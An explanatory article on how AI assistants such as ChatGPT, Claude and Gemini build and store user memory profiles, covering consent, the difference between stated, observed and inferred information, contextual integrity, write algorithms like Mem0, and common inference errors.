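# User profiles and memory in AI assistants: consent, stated and inferred data, and limits on what is recorded

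## What an AI assistant's memory of a user is

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language. Its memory of a user is the information about them that it stores and can use in later conversations. The companies behind the largest assistants have been adding memory since 2024. All the stored information about one user is that user's profile, and a single item, such as "prefers short answers", is an entry. Because a profile can include a job title, a diagnosis or a guess about the user's marriage, and the software often writes it without the user asking, it matters what an assistant may record and who decides.

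### How a model with no memory appears to remember

Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. What the model has learned is stored in billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set during training and then freeze, so conversations don't change them. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes an Anthropic engineer who describes the Claude model as a file that never changes, with tens of thousands of identical servers loading the same copy.

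The model keeps nothing between messages, even in the same chat. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so to continue a conversation, a developer's program has to send the earlier messages again with each new one. Chat products do this without showing the user. The earlier messages and the new one must all fit in the context window, which is the most text a model can handle in one request.

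In the designs described here, an AI assistant remembers a user across conversations because software gives the model stored text about them. In the version of ChatGPT that Willison described in 2024, the model could call a function to save a short note, such as a name or a preference, and the software then added that note to later chats without showing it to the user. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that the big commercial assistants have converged on a similar design, in which the model receives a list of statements about the user at the start of each conversation. Software can also search a larger store and fetch only what seems relevant. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026), a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, gives the example of a user who asks for dinner recommendations without mentioning a gluten allergy, while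 the system retrieves an old note about it.

Many users misunderstand how this memory works. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed that memory ended with the chat window, while others suspected that the company was training the model on their chats. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, treats "it remembers everything about me" and "it remembers nothing" as one confusion, and suggests asking whether a given product keeps the information in the weights, in the context, or in separate storage. A profile is kept in separate storage, and the software adds parts of it to the context. The belief that an assistant remembers everything became more accurate in 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw on whole past conversations. Willison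 (2025) conceded that the earlier correction of this belief no longer held for people who had the new feature, although the model's weights remained fixed.

### Training data, chat logs and custom instructions

Training data is the text developers use to set a model's weights. A user's chats can become part of it, but through a different process from memory and under a different setting. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, the company may use both chats and remembered information to improve its models when "Improve the model for everyone" is on in a personal account. A user can have memory on and that setting off, or the reverse.

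A chat log is the record of a conversation. Sampson and Bogen (2025) point out in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a Center for Democracy & Technology brief, that providers may keep logs for debugging or further training even when they don't use them for personalization. A log becomes part of memory once the assistant can draw on it in a later conversation. ChatGPT can use saved memories, which are stored separately from chats, and, if the user allows it, past chats as well, so the same fact may be stored in two places.

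Custom instructions are text that the user writes in a settings field to tell the assistant what it should know and how it should respond. According to the September 2026 version of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the limit is 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 for most other subscribers. ChatGPT applies the text to every chat immediately, and the user can edit or delete it at any time. Custom instructions and memory are much alike for the model, since both arrive as text about the user alongside the request, but they differ in who wrote them. A user who types "I am vegetarian" into the settings field chooses what to record, how to word it and when. OpenAI's product labels blur this distinction a little, because the company also lists custom instructions among the sources that its Memory feature can use.

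### Stated, observed and inferred information

Stated information is what the user explicitly said about themselves, either quoted or faithfully paraphrased. Observed information is a record of what the user did or asked for, with no conclusions added. Inferred information is a conclusion about the user that goes beyond what they said or did.

This division predates chatbots. The World Economic Forum's *Personal Data* (2011) sorted personal data into volunteered data, such as a social network profile; observed data, such as a phone's location; and inferred data, such as a credit score. The OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* reproduces a finer scheme by Martin Abrams, which also rates people's awareness of each kind as high for data they provide, mixed for data others observe, and low for inferences. People can rarely object to a record they do not know about, which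 is much of the reason for separating the kinds.

In those older examples, each kind of data arrives separately, through a form, a sensor or a calculation. In a chat, everything starts as sentences that the user typed, so the kinds are easier to confuse. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes software that first extracts facts from the messages and then draws conclusions from those facts using general knowledge about the world. The paper uses "memory" only for the extracted facts. Since a stored profile can also contain the conclusions, a wider sense of the word that covers both is more useful.

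Suppose a user writes:

> "I've had a fever for three weeks. Help me tell my manager I can't come in on Friday. I don't want it to look like last year. And suggest a vegetarian dinner."

An assistant could store any of these entries afterwards:

| Possible entry | Kind | Basis in the message |
|---|---|---|
| "Has had a fever for three weeks" | Stated | The user's own words |
| "Asked for a vegetarian dinner" | Observed | The request itself |
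| "Is vegetarian" | Inferred | One request for one meal |
| "Has a chronic illness" | Inferred | The length of the fever, and "last year" |
| "Fears for their job" | Inferred | The worry about how the absence will look |
| "Manager took an absence badly last year" | Inferred, about another person | The mention of a manager, and "last year" |

Each of these inferences is plausible but could be wrong. The dinner may be for a guest. Loomba and Leong describe this kind of error, in which a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and a system that infers too readily concludes that the user no longer has the allergy. Three weeks of fever may come from an infection that clears up, and "last year" could refer to an illness, a quarrel or a missed deadline. Monteiro and colleagues give a similar example from their own software, which inferred "May Feel Work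 Pressure While Sick" with 78% confidence from a request for help with a sick-leave note, a recurring fever and a promise to send a client handoff that night.

The stated entry can mislead too, because it goes out of date. "Has had a fever for three weeks" is accurate when it is recorded but misleading by the following month, when it may look like evidence for "has a chronic illness". *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends that any display of memory separate the user's statements from the system's interpretations, and temporary states from recurring preferences.

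### Contextual integrity

The kind of an entry does not determine whether an assistant should have it. Researchers most often approach that question with contextual integrity, a theory developed by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. Nissenbaum (2019) explicitly distinguishes privacy in this sense from secrecy in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. Clients expect lawyers to disclose their own educational credentials, and this violates no one's privacy. But a friend who passes on the details of someone's troubled marriage does wrong, even though it was fine to tell the friend.

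A description of an information flow has five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information is passed on). In the example message, the user is both subject and sender, the assistant is the recipient, and the type is health information. The user does not state the condition, but it is presumably that the assistant will use the information about the fever to write the note. The note creates a second flow, from the user to the manager, and the user has not said whether the note should mention the fever.

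Consent is only one of many possible transmission principles in this scheme, alongside "in confidence" or "required by law". Nissenbaum contrasts the theory with the "notice and choice" approach of most websites, under which any practice is acceptable once the company has told people about it and let them refuse. In *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider describe an alternative procedure in which one names the context, describes the information flow, and checks whether it fits the norms that govern it. If it does, the analysis stops. If it breaks a norm, or if no norm exists yet, one weighs the interests of the people affected, wider moral and political values, and the purposes of the context. Purposes matter in medicine, for example, because patients who fear that information will leak may lie to their doctors or stay away. Zhang and colleagues found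 similar behavior among users of AI assistants, who withheld or disguised details to protect themselves.

Applying the theory to memory is hard because one assistant serves many contexts. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) argues that the harm lies in moving information between contexts, because people who share medical details while seeking health advice have not agreed to see those details in their professional work, even if they opted into a memory feature. A crude reading of the theory misses this move. When the fever resurfaces in a later chat about a job application, the user is still the person who supplied it and the assistant is still what received it. To capture the change, one can describe the recipient by its role at the time, as Nissenbaum does with physicians and employers, or add a sixth parameter for use. The computer scientist Anupam Datta proposed the sixth parameter, and Nissenbaum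 wrote in 2019 of being "increasingly persuaded" by it. The case for it seems strong for assistants.

The source of the norms is also in doubt. Nissenbaum's theory presumes in favour of established norms, but Nissenbaum grants critics' point that these may only reflect what suits the powerful. Assistants that remember are so new that many cases will have no established norm yet. Still, people seem to judge by more than how sensitive the information is. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences from their own histories. The participants were more curious than distressed, but they were markedly less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the provider doing so. The group was small, but a theory that takes into account who receives information would predict this result.

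Nissenbaum also rejects the usual defence of inferring personal information, that a company entitled to purchase data is entitled to whatever it can work out from them. The American retailer Target, for example, worked out from purchase records which of its customers were pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that the norms for information about vitamin and toiletry purchases do not cover pregnancy, and that if anything the stricter norms for pregnancy should also apply to the vitamin purchases. By the same reasoning, asking for a vegetarian dinner does not give an assistant permission to record the user's diet, and mentioning a fever does not give it permission to record "has a chronic illness".

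### Advertising profiles and the appeal of memory

Target's inference belongs to an older kind of profile, which companies build from clicks, purchases and locations. Data brokers sort people into marketing categories with labels such as "Rural Everlasting" (older, less educated rural people with low net worth), and people seldom see their labels. An assistant's profile comes from what someone chose to write, often at length and about things they would never type into a search box. According to Stanford HAI's workshop report *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a single conversation can hold more nuanced personal context than years of click logs. The entries can be plain sentences, which are easier to check than a marketing score but also reveal more to anyone who reads them. The two kinds of profile overlap, though. Sampson and Bogen note that some assistants model users with techniques like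 those of targeted advertising, and Monteiro and colleagues report that OpenAI has introduced ads based on the content of conversations.

People still have good reasons to want memory. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees liked not having to re-enter everything for the same large assignment, and some hoped for the closeness of talking to someone who knows them. The benefit to answer quality is less certain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants built memory profiles from their own ChatGPT use and recent experiences, then made about 1,000 comparisons between pairs of answers to their own queries. They did not consistently prefer answers that drew on memory, and in some cases they strongly preferred the one without it. The scope of memory also seems to matter. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people using ChatGPT for software work, some participants valued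 memory that stayed within a project and were uneasy about personal facts turning up in unrelated chats, and one wanted the assistant "to feel like a machine".

### What "consent" can refer to

Saying that users consented to memory can mean that they agreed to turn memory on, to let the assistant save a particular item, or to let it use that item for a new purpose. These are separate decisions regardless of the conditions the law places on consent.

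Users choose whether to switch memory on before most of the entries exist. The person with the fever may have switched it on months earlier with recipes in mind, or may never have changed the default setting. Choosing what to save is a separate decision, and users seldom make it themselves. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,050 entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. Using an item for a new purpose is a third step that comes later, when information about the fever influences a cover letter, an advertisement or the training of the next model.

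Zhang and colleagues' interviewees wanted a say when the system creates an entry, and limits on what it could do with the entry afterwards. Exercising that control takes effort. Stanford HAI's report warns that systems which depend on people deliberately and continually supplying their own data create a usability burden that does not scale, and a prompt after every message could fail for the same reason. A single switch is easy to use, but it leaves the software and the company behind it to decide what to record and how to use it later. The manager in the example has no say in any of these decisions and may never learn that the entry exists.

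## How conversations become stored entries

Once memory is on, most decisions about what to record happen at the write step, when software adds, changes or removes an entry. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm used by one example, a memory system of the same name that developers can build into their own assistants. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each use a different method, and OpenAI and Anthropic both changed theirs in 2026.

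### The write step in Mem0

Mem0 works in two phases, extraction and update. In extraction, a language model receives the latest exchange, usually one user message and the assistant's reply, along with a summary of the conversation so far and some earlier messages (ten in the Mem0 paper's experiments). It returns a list of candidate facts. In the update phase, the software finds the stored entries closest in meaning to each candidate (also ten in the experiments). The model then adds the candidate, updates an existing entry with it, deletes an entry that the candidate contradicts, or does nothing.

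Slightly simplified, and with one addition, the whole step looks like this:

```
for each new exchange (user message + reply):
    candidates = model extracts facts from the exchange,
                 given a summary and the 10 messages before it
    for each candidate:
        similar   = the 10 stored entries closest in meaning
        operation = model chooses, given candidate and similar
        record    = candidate + date + source messages
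        ADD:     store record as a new entry
        UPDATE:  replace the related entry with record,
                 if record contains more information
        DELETE:  remove the entry that candidate contradicts
        NOOP:    change nothing
```

Some memory systems record which messages a stored fact came from. Mem0's published algorithm does not, though its entries carry a date. Chhikara and colleagues describe LoCoMo, a research project that produced both a memory system and a test for such systems. Its memory system stores each statement about a speaker with references to the turns of dialogue that support it.

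Chhikara and colleagues had the language model select the operation, with no fixed rule for what counts as a contradiction or what makes one entry more informative than another. Their experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI.

Suppose the person with the fever already has a profile with three entries: "Has a fever", "Often cooks steak" and "Reports to a manager". The message about the sick note and the vegetarian dinner could change the profile as follows.

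| Candidate fact | Closest existing entry | Operation | Effect on the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Has had a fever for three weeks" | "Has a fever" | UPDATE | The longer entry replaces the shorter one |
| "Is vegetarian" | "Often cooks steak" | DELETE | The entry about steak disappears |
| "Reports to a manager" | "Reports to a manager" | NOOP | None |
| "Will miss work on Friday" | None | ADD | A new entry appears |

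A real model might choose differently, but each of these operations fits the published rules. The deletion is the most worrying, because the user asked for one vegetarian dinner, possibly for a guest, and it erased something they may have told the assistant outright. The published algorithm also doesn't store the new fact when it deletes the old one, so the profile is left with nothing about diet. The entry "Will miss work on Friday" is accurate for a few days but stays until a later message contradicts it.

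The published results don't show how often such mistakes happen. Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0 on ten long conversations from LoCoMo, with about 200 questions on each, and used a language model to grade the answers. Mem0 scored 26% higher than OpenAI's memory in relative terms. The test measures how well a system retrieves what the speakers said, but not whether they would have wanted it stored. The researchers left out questions that the conversations don't answer, because the dataset provided no reference answers for them. Those questions might have exposed a system that answers from facts it made up.

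In April 2026 Mem0 stopped updating and deleting entries. According to the company's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), overwriting had sometimes erased key information, and deletion had sometimes removed facts that mattered later. The new version makes a single call to the model and only adds entries. In an example from *Platform*, Mem0's migration guide for developers, a user moves from New York to San Francisco and the profile keeps both facts, each with its place in time. "Often cooks steak" would now remain alongside "Is vegetarian". Mem0's score on LoCoMo rose from 71.4 to 92.5, and the typical extraction time fell from about two seconds to one.

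Keeping everything also has drawbacks. Profiles grow indefinitely unless the developer sets expiry dates or deletes entries, and the software must resolve contradictions each time it looks something up, which it doesn't yet do well. On BEAM, a test with much longer histories, the new version scored 35.7 for resolving contradictions at the one-million-token size (a token is a short piece of text), its lowest score across the ten categories.

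Mem0's old version often ignored what the assistant itself had said, but the new one also stores the assistant's statements "with equal weight". This is useful when the assistant has just booked a flight. But if an assistant replies to the fever message with "since you're vegetarian, try a lentil curry", the same rule could store that guess as a fact. Mem0 rolled the new version out automatically to every project on its platform. The people who chat with those projects' assistants had no part in the decision, and developers who need the old behavior must contact support.

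### ChatGPT: from saved notes to "dreaming"

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 and launched it that April. In this design, which OpenAI calls saved memories, ChatGPT wrote entries only during a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask it to remember something specific or let it pick up details by itself. In one of the company's examples, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card. The parent never asked for that entry about someone else. In September 2024, after feedback from the test, OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice that led to the list of entries, so users could at least see the change and undo it.

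OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, describes saved memories more narrowly, as relying on strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. This seems inconsistent with the analysis of 80 users' entries mentioned earlier, in which the system had created nearly all of the entries without being asked, unless a passing remark can also count as a strong cue.

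OpenAI calls its background synthesis "dreaming". A process outside the chat reviews many of the user's conversations and writes the profile from them. A detail can therefore enter the profile even if neither the user nor the model singled it out when it came up. The first version, in April 2025, worked alongside saved memories. OpenAI rebuilt it in June 2026 and began releasing it to paying subscribers in the United States, and planned to extend it to free users in the following weeks. The wider release was practical because the company had cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth.

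Background synthesis can correct an outdated entry, which saved memories did badly. In OpenAI's example, the profile first records that the user is going to Singapore in July, and after the trip the process rewrites this as "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The new wording stops ChatGPT from recommending restaurants in the wrong country, but it is an inference, because the user stated only a plan and the software recorded it as an event once the date had passed. If an employer cancelled the trip and the user never mentioned it, the profile would record a trip that didn't happen. The fever example has the same problem, since the passage of time alone doesn't establish whether the user recovered.

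OpenAI's three goals for ChatGPT's memory are to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current as time passes. The company compared its 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems on each goal and reported improvements. To test whether ChatGPT carries context forward, OpenAI asks questions that require a fact about the user, such as which camera they own, and rewards the model for using the fact correctly. To test whether it follows preferences and constraints, OpenAI uses cases such as a vegetarian asking for meal ideas.

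The announcement lists no privacy measure among these goals. One of its sample preferences, "don't bring up Stan again", comes close, but it limits what ChatGPT mentions, not what it stores. OpenAI does address privacy outside these goals. In 2024 it wrote that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users asked it to, and the 2026 announcement describes a page where users can review and correct their memory. But the reported gains are not evidence that the new system records only what it should, because a test that rewards recall doesn't reward a system for leaving something out.

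### What prose does to provenance

Provenance is the link from an entry back to the messages it came from. It lets a user who finds "Has a chronic illness" in a profile open the conversation and see whether they said so. A list of separate entries can hold such a link for each item, but a paragraph that blends dozens of conversations would need one for nearly every clause.

*I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) includes parts of one such text. Willison had asked ChatGPT to copy out everything under four headings, including "Helpful User Insights" and "User Interaction Metadata". The copy is reliable only if the model repeated the text faithfully, but Johann Rehberger had separately found that ChatGPT inserted a detailed summary into each new chat. One passage called Willison an avid birdwatcher "with a particular fondness for pelicans". It cited conversations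 between June and October 2024 about pelican migration, pelican jokes, fictional pelicans and local wildlife.

The evidence given for the entries consists of topics and months. A reader can guess roughly where to look, but can't open the messages or tell how much of the birdwatching entry is based on jokes. Another section listed statistics that the user had never supplied, including average message length and a rating of 25% of recent messages as "good interaction quality". Willison found the selection fairly sensible and was relieved that a silly conversation about a Russian walrus hadn't dominated it. Willison objected to the loss of control, since the earlier saved notes could be read and deleted one at a time, while the new summary went into every chat without Willison's explicit permission.

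After the fever message, a background process might write:

> "The user is a vegetarian with ongoing health problems who worries about how absences look to their manager."

This invented sentence is short and plausible, and it combines three inferences with the stated fact that the user has a manager. The user did mention a fever, but the sentence records it as "ongoing health problems". Anyone correcting the sentence first has to separate what the user said from what was inferred, and the wording doesn't show which is which.

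OpenAI wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT's saved memories weren't linked to specific conversations, so the change to prose didn't remove any links. But a saved memory was usually short enough to judge on its own. According to the October 2026 version of OpenAI's help page, a "Sources" list may now appear under a response and point to a past chat, file or saved memory that shaped it. The company warns that the list may not show every factor. The list is also attached to the response rather than the stored entry, so a user may learn where a piece of information came from only after ChatGPT has used it.

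The memory summary that users can open in ChatGPT has a similar limit. It gives only a high-level view of what the system may use, so it does not show users their whole profile. OpenAI states that it can omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary".

### Claude's topic files and search

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. Claude's older memory summarized a user's chats in the background and refreshed the summary every 24 hours. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced it for most users. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the new design, in which Claude adds to memory during the chat, in short files that each cover one topic. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, Claude takes account of it in the next conversation. Claude saves such details on its own, and users can also tell it to "remember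 this".

The files are easier to check than one long summary because the user can open a topic and edit or delete it, but they don't restore the link between an entry and its conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, deleting a chat changed the synthesis in the older system, whereas entries in the new one remain until the user deletes them separately. The same help page lists the people and places in a user's life among the things Claude remembers, which would include the manager in the fever message.

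Memory is on by default for Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, and off by default for Team and Enterprise plans, where an owner must enable it. So Anthropic made the decision to record for most individual users, unless they changed the setting. Sensitive subjects such as health have a stricter default, so Claude shouldn't save a detail like a user's fever unless the user has opted in. Anthropic says a notice appears above the message box when Claude saves something on one of these subjects, but mentions no such notice for ordinary topics.

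On paid plans, Claude can also search old conversations, which doesn't require saving entries from them first. A user can ask what they discussed about a subject, and Claude retrieves passages from earlier chats. The search appears in the chat as a visible action, and the answer cites and links to the original chats, so the user can see what they wrote, in their own words, and when. The drawback is that search can draw on much more than a topic file, which contains only what Claude selected. A search outside projects (separate workspaces for related chats) can use every chat outside them, including remarks that no one would have thought worth saving. Anthropic turns search on by default once the feature is available on an account, but users can turn it off or use an incognito chat, which search can't access.

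### Gemini's saved information and memory summary

Gemini, Google's assistant, has long kept some entries that users write themselves. Users decide what to record in these entries and when. According to Google's undated help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, they can type entries into a settings page or dictate them in a chat, as in "Remember that I don't own a car".

Gemini also learns preferences over time without being asked. In late October 2026, Oberoi (2026) reported in *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* that Google was developing a separate "Remembered items" page for text and images that users had explicitly asked Gemini to keep. The page wasn't fully functional yet. If Google releases it, users could tell what they asked Gemini to remember from what it learned on its own, a distinction that can easily be lost in a combined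 profile.

Google released Memory summary in November 2026. *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary* (Davies, 2026) calls it a snapshot of what Gemini remembers about someone from their conversations. It sorts personal details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, according to *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026). Users can edit or remove the details and view a history of changes. The history provides modest provenance because it can show when an entry changed, even if it doesn't lead back to a message. Officially, the feature was for adults in the United States who paid for a Google AI plan. Keverenge found it working on a free account outside the country, though only in a browser.

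Gemini's new Memory summary page changes what people can see more than what Gemini records. Ellis (2026) points out in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* that Gemini stores information about its users whether they know it or not. The page lets them find out after the information has been stored.

Users can also import an entire profile from a competing assistant. Google's *Make the switch* describes a feature in which the user pastes a prompt into their current assistant, copies the summary it produces, and pastes that into Gemini. The user can read the summary before sharing it, which gives them more chance to review it than when an assistant saves entries automatically. But Gemini also receives any wrong guesses the first assistant made, without the messages that could show they were wrong.

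The table compares these routes. OpenAI's announcements mostly explain how to turn memory off without stating a default for each plan, so the fourth column gives the closest information available for ChatGPT.

| Product and date | Who starts the write | When it happens | On by default? | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories (tested February 2024, launched April 2024) | The user, by asking, or the model | During the chat | Users can turn it off | A list of entries; a "Memory updated" notice from September 2024 |
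| ChatGPT chat history, with the first version of dreaming (April 2025) | Background software | Outside the chat | Active unless the user had opted out of memory | Whatever ChatGPT answers when asked what it remembers |
| ChatGPT, rebuilt dreaming (June 2026; settings as of October 2026) | Background software; the user, through corrections | Outside the chat, with revisions as time passes | Off by default in healthcare and other regulated workspaces; users elsewhere can turn it off | A high-level summary, and "Sources" under some answers |
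| Claude, older synthesis (Enterprise plans only, as of August 2026) | Background software | Every 24 hours | Yes, for the organization | A summary the user can edit |
| Claude topic files (August 2026) | The model, or the user with "remember this" | During the chat | Yes on Free, Pro and Max; no on Team and Enterprise | A list of short files by topic |
| Claude chat search (August 2026) | Nobody, as it writes no entry | When Claude needs an old chat | Yes, on paid plans | The search itself, and links to old chats |
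| Gemini saved information (undated help page) | The user | In settings or during a chat | Needs an action by the user | A list in settings |
| Gemini learned memory, with Memory summary (November 2026) | The software; the user, through edits | Over time, from chats | The summary requires the Memory and Keep Activity settings to be on | Details by category, with a history of changes |

### A gate before the profile: Jarvis

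All the automatic routes in the table let software record things that the user merely mentioned. Jarvis, a voice assistant that researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the technology company Tencent presented in October 2026, sets a stricter condition. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Jarvis* that the assistant adds information to a user's profile only when a classifier, a model that picks among fixed options, is at least 0.8 confident that the speaker has stated a lasting fact about themselves or asked Jarvis to remember one. This is a memory gate, a check that blocks some information before it enters memory, and it typically takes about a third of a second.

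The main example is a snack budget. "I usually spend forty dollars" is worth keeping. "Only sixty tonight" applies only to tonight's shopping, so Jarvis attaches it to that task and leaves the usual budget unchanged. "Tell him I'll call back" was meant for someone else, and a device that listens to a room often picks up such remarks.

The fever message would probably add nothing to a Jarvis profile. A three-week fever isn't obviously a lasting fact, the dinner request is part of a task, and the user never said that they were vegetarian or chronically ill. The manager's reaction last year isn't a fact about the user. Only an explicit correction can replace a saved record in Jarvis, so a single vegetarian dinner could not erase an entry about steak.

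Jarvis keeps information about where its entries came from, which prose profiles lose. Each record lists the events it came from, the period for which it is valid, whether it is still active, and any older record it replaced. The assistant tells the user it has saved something only after the software has confirmed the write. Jarvis shows that a system can write entries automatically and still track their sources, although a research prototype doesn't have to serve hundreds of millions of people cheaply.

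Even if the rule works as described, it filters by permanence and not by sensitivity, so "I have diabetes" would pass because it is a lasting fact about the speaker. The rule also applies only to the profile. Jarvis separately stores past tasks and their results, which it can consult in later sessions, so a request for a vegetarian dinner could still be recorded there.

The experiments don't show how well the gate works. Wang and colleagues asked 80 questions about 20 spoken conversations and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Two versions of Jarvis's memory averaged 4.19 and 4.41, against 1.45 for a rival system that reduced each conversation to brief notes. The researchers attribute the difference to Jarvis storing what both speakers said. This result supports keeping more to improve recall, but the researchers don't report how often the gate admits a passing remark or rejects a lasting fact.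 A confidence of 0.8 doesn't by itself mean that the classifier is right 80% of the time.

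## How assistants infer what users did not say

A profile can include conclusions the user never stated, such as "Has a chronic illness", because a language model can combine a message with what it has learned about people in general. The model draws these conclusions after software has extracted facts from the messages, and they often have confidence scores.

### General User Models and the Reflective Layer

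*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a General User Model, or GUM, which builds a profile from whatever a person does on a computer. A language model takes observations, which are factual records such as screenshots and emails, and writes propositions, which are plain sentences about the user, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, "User is invited to friend's wedding" gets a confidence of 1.0. "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding" gets 0.4, because the invitation doesn't mention a suit and the user may already own one.

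GUM has four steps. In the Audit step, a model checks whether the user would expect the system to record an observation, using questions from the theory of contextual integrity about the type of data, its subject and its recipient. This step should block a bank password, for example. In the Propose step, the model writes how the observation relates to the user, then a proposition about the user, and then a confidence score from 1 to 10. It also estimates how soon the proposition will be out of date. The Retrieve step finds similar propositions already in the profile, and the Revise step rewrites the old and new propositions together.

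Revision can strengthen a conclusion quickly. In one of Shaikh and colleagues' examples, the profile contains "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. A new proposition, also at 6, is that the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. GUM revises these to "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10, even though this claims more than either original. GUM preserves provenance, so a user could trace the revised proposition back to the observations and see how few there were.

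Monteiro and colleagues adapted this design to ChatGPT histories in a research tool called the Reflective Layer, the source of the "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick" example. GUM mostly supplies its propositions to other programs, while the Reflective Layer shows its inferences to the user. A small model, GPT-4.1 Mini, extracts observations from the user's messages and links each to its source. A stronger model, GPT-5.1 Chat, combines them with related observations from earlier chats and writes inferences in six categories: identity, psychometric traits, interests, behavioral patterns, relationships and goals. It also scores each inference's sensitivity and merges duplicates.

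Such a system might process the message about the fever, the manager and the vegetarian dinner as follows. The confidence figures are illustrative.

| Observation | General knowledge the model adds | Possible inference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Has had a fever for three weeks" | Most infections clear up sooner | "Has a chronic illness" | 0.5 |
| "Doesn't want the absence to look like last year" | People worry about absences when their job is at risk | "Fears for their job" | 0.4 |
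| "Asked for a vegetarian dinner" | People mostly ask for food they eat themselves | "Is vegetarian" | 0.6 |

Earlier chats could raise or lower these figures. An old request for a steak recipe should lower the confidence in "Is vegetarian", and a question about long-term medication would raise the confidence in "Has a chronic illness".

Inferences accumulate quickly. The Reflective Layer extracted 9,973 observations from 3,746 messages by 18 people and produced 7,395 inferences, about two per message. It used only part of each person's history, at most four messages from each of up to 100 recent conversations.

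### Testing whether an entry is stated or inferred

An entry in a user profile is stated information if it must be true whenever everything the user said about themselves is true. If the entry could still be false, the system must have added outside knowledge, and the entry is inferred. Observed information passes a similar test. For example, the entry "Asked for a vegetarian dinner" must be true if the user sent the request.

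Knowing what words mean doesn't count as outside knowledge. "My wife is away and I have to cook for three" entails "Is married" but not "Has children", since the other two could be guests. A stated entry about something temporary, such as the fever, also needs a date to keep passing the test.

Whether an entry is stated or inferred depends on where it came from, not on whether it is true or harmless. A stated entry can be false, because users can lie. It can also be sensitive, as "I have diabetes" is, while "Enjoys cooking" may be a guess that nobody minds. Inferring information doesn't make it less sensitive, and the law can treat a guess about someone's health as health data.

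The test is harder to apply when the user isn't speaking for themselves. Suppose someone writes, "What are the early signs of bipolar disorder? I'm asking for a friend." This entails that the user asked about bipolar disorder, but not that they have it. People sometimes say "a friend" when they mean themselves, so it may be reasonable to suspect that the user has the disorder, but that is still an inference. Recording that the friend may have the disorder is closer to what the user said, but it puts a health detail about someone else in the user's profile.

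The test refers to what users say about themselves because a first-person prompt can be fiction. "I'm a retired detective with a drinking problem. Continue my story" is in the first person but gives no facts about the user. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) reports a similar case, in which software wrongly concluded from a prompt for a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience.

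Pasted text causes the same problem. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study pasted in a job description while applying for the role, and the Reflective Layer treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. GUM similarly treated the bait in a phishing email as the recipient's own interest, with fairly high confidence. On a shared account, even a sincere first-person statement may come from someone else. Software often can't determine who wrote a passage or whether they meant it, and when that is unclear, it is safer to treat the profile entry as inferred.

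An assistant can also mistake a single request for a habit. It might infer "Is learning French" from "Translate this into French", when the user has asked for only one translation. Zhang, Liu and August describe this error too. A participant in the Reflective Layer study wanted to be able to reply to such an inference with "I only asked you one time."

The most common error seems to be inferring a broad trait from narrow evidence. Zhang, Liu and August had a model extract lasting facts and preferences from real ChatGPT conversations and from artificial ones that researchers use for testing. Three annotators judged 1,983 of these attributes. The rate of problems was 22 percentage points higher for attributes from real conversations than for those from artificial ones. Of the 1,225 attributes that annotators rejected or were unsure about, 54% inferred a broad trait from narrow evidence, 20%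 lacked evidence in the excerpt, and 16% confused the content of a task with facts about the user. These shares are approximate because another model sorted the errors. The annotators also didn't know the users, and they agreed with one another only modestly.

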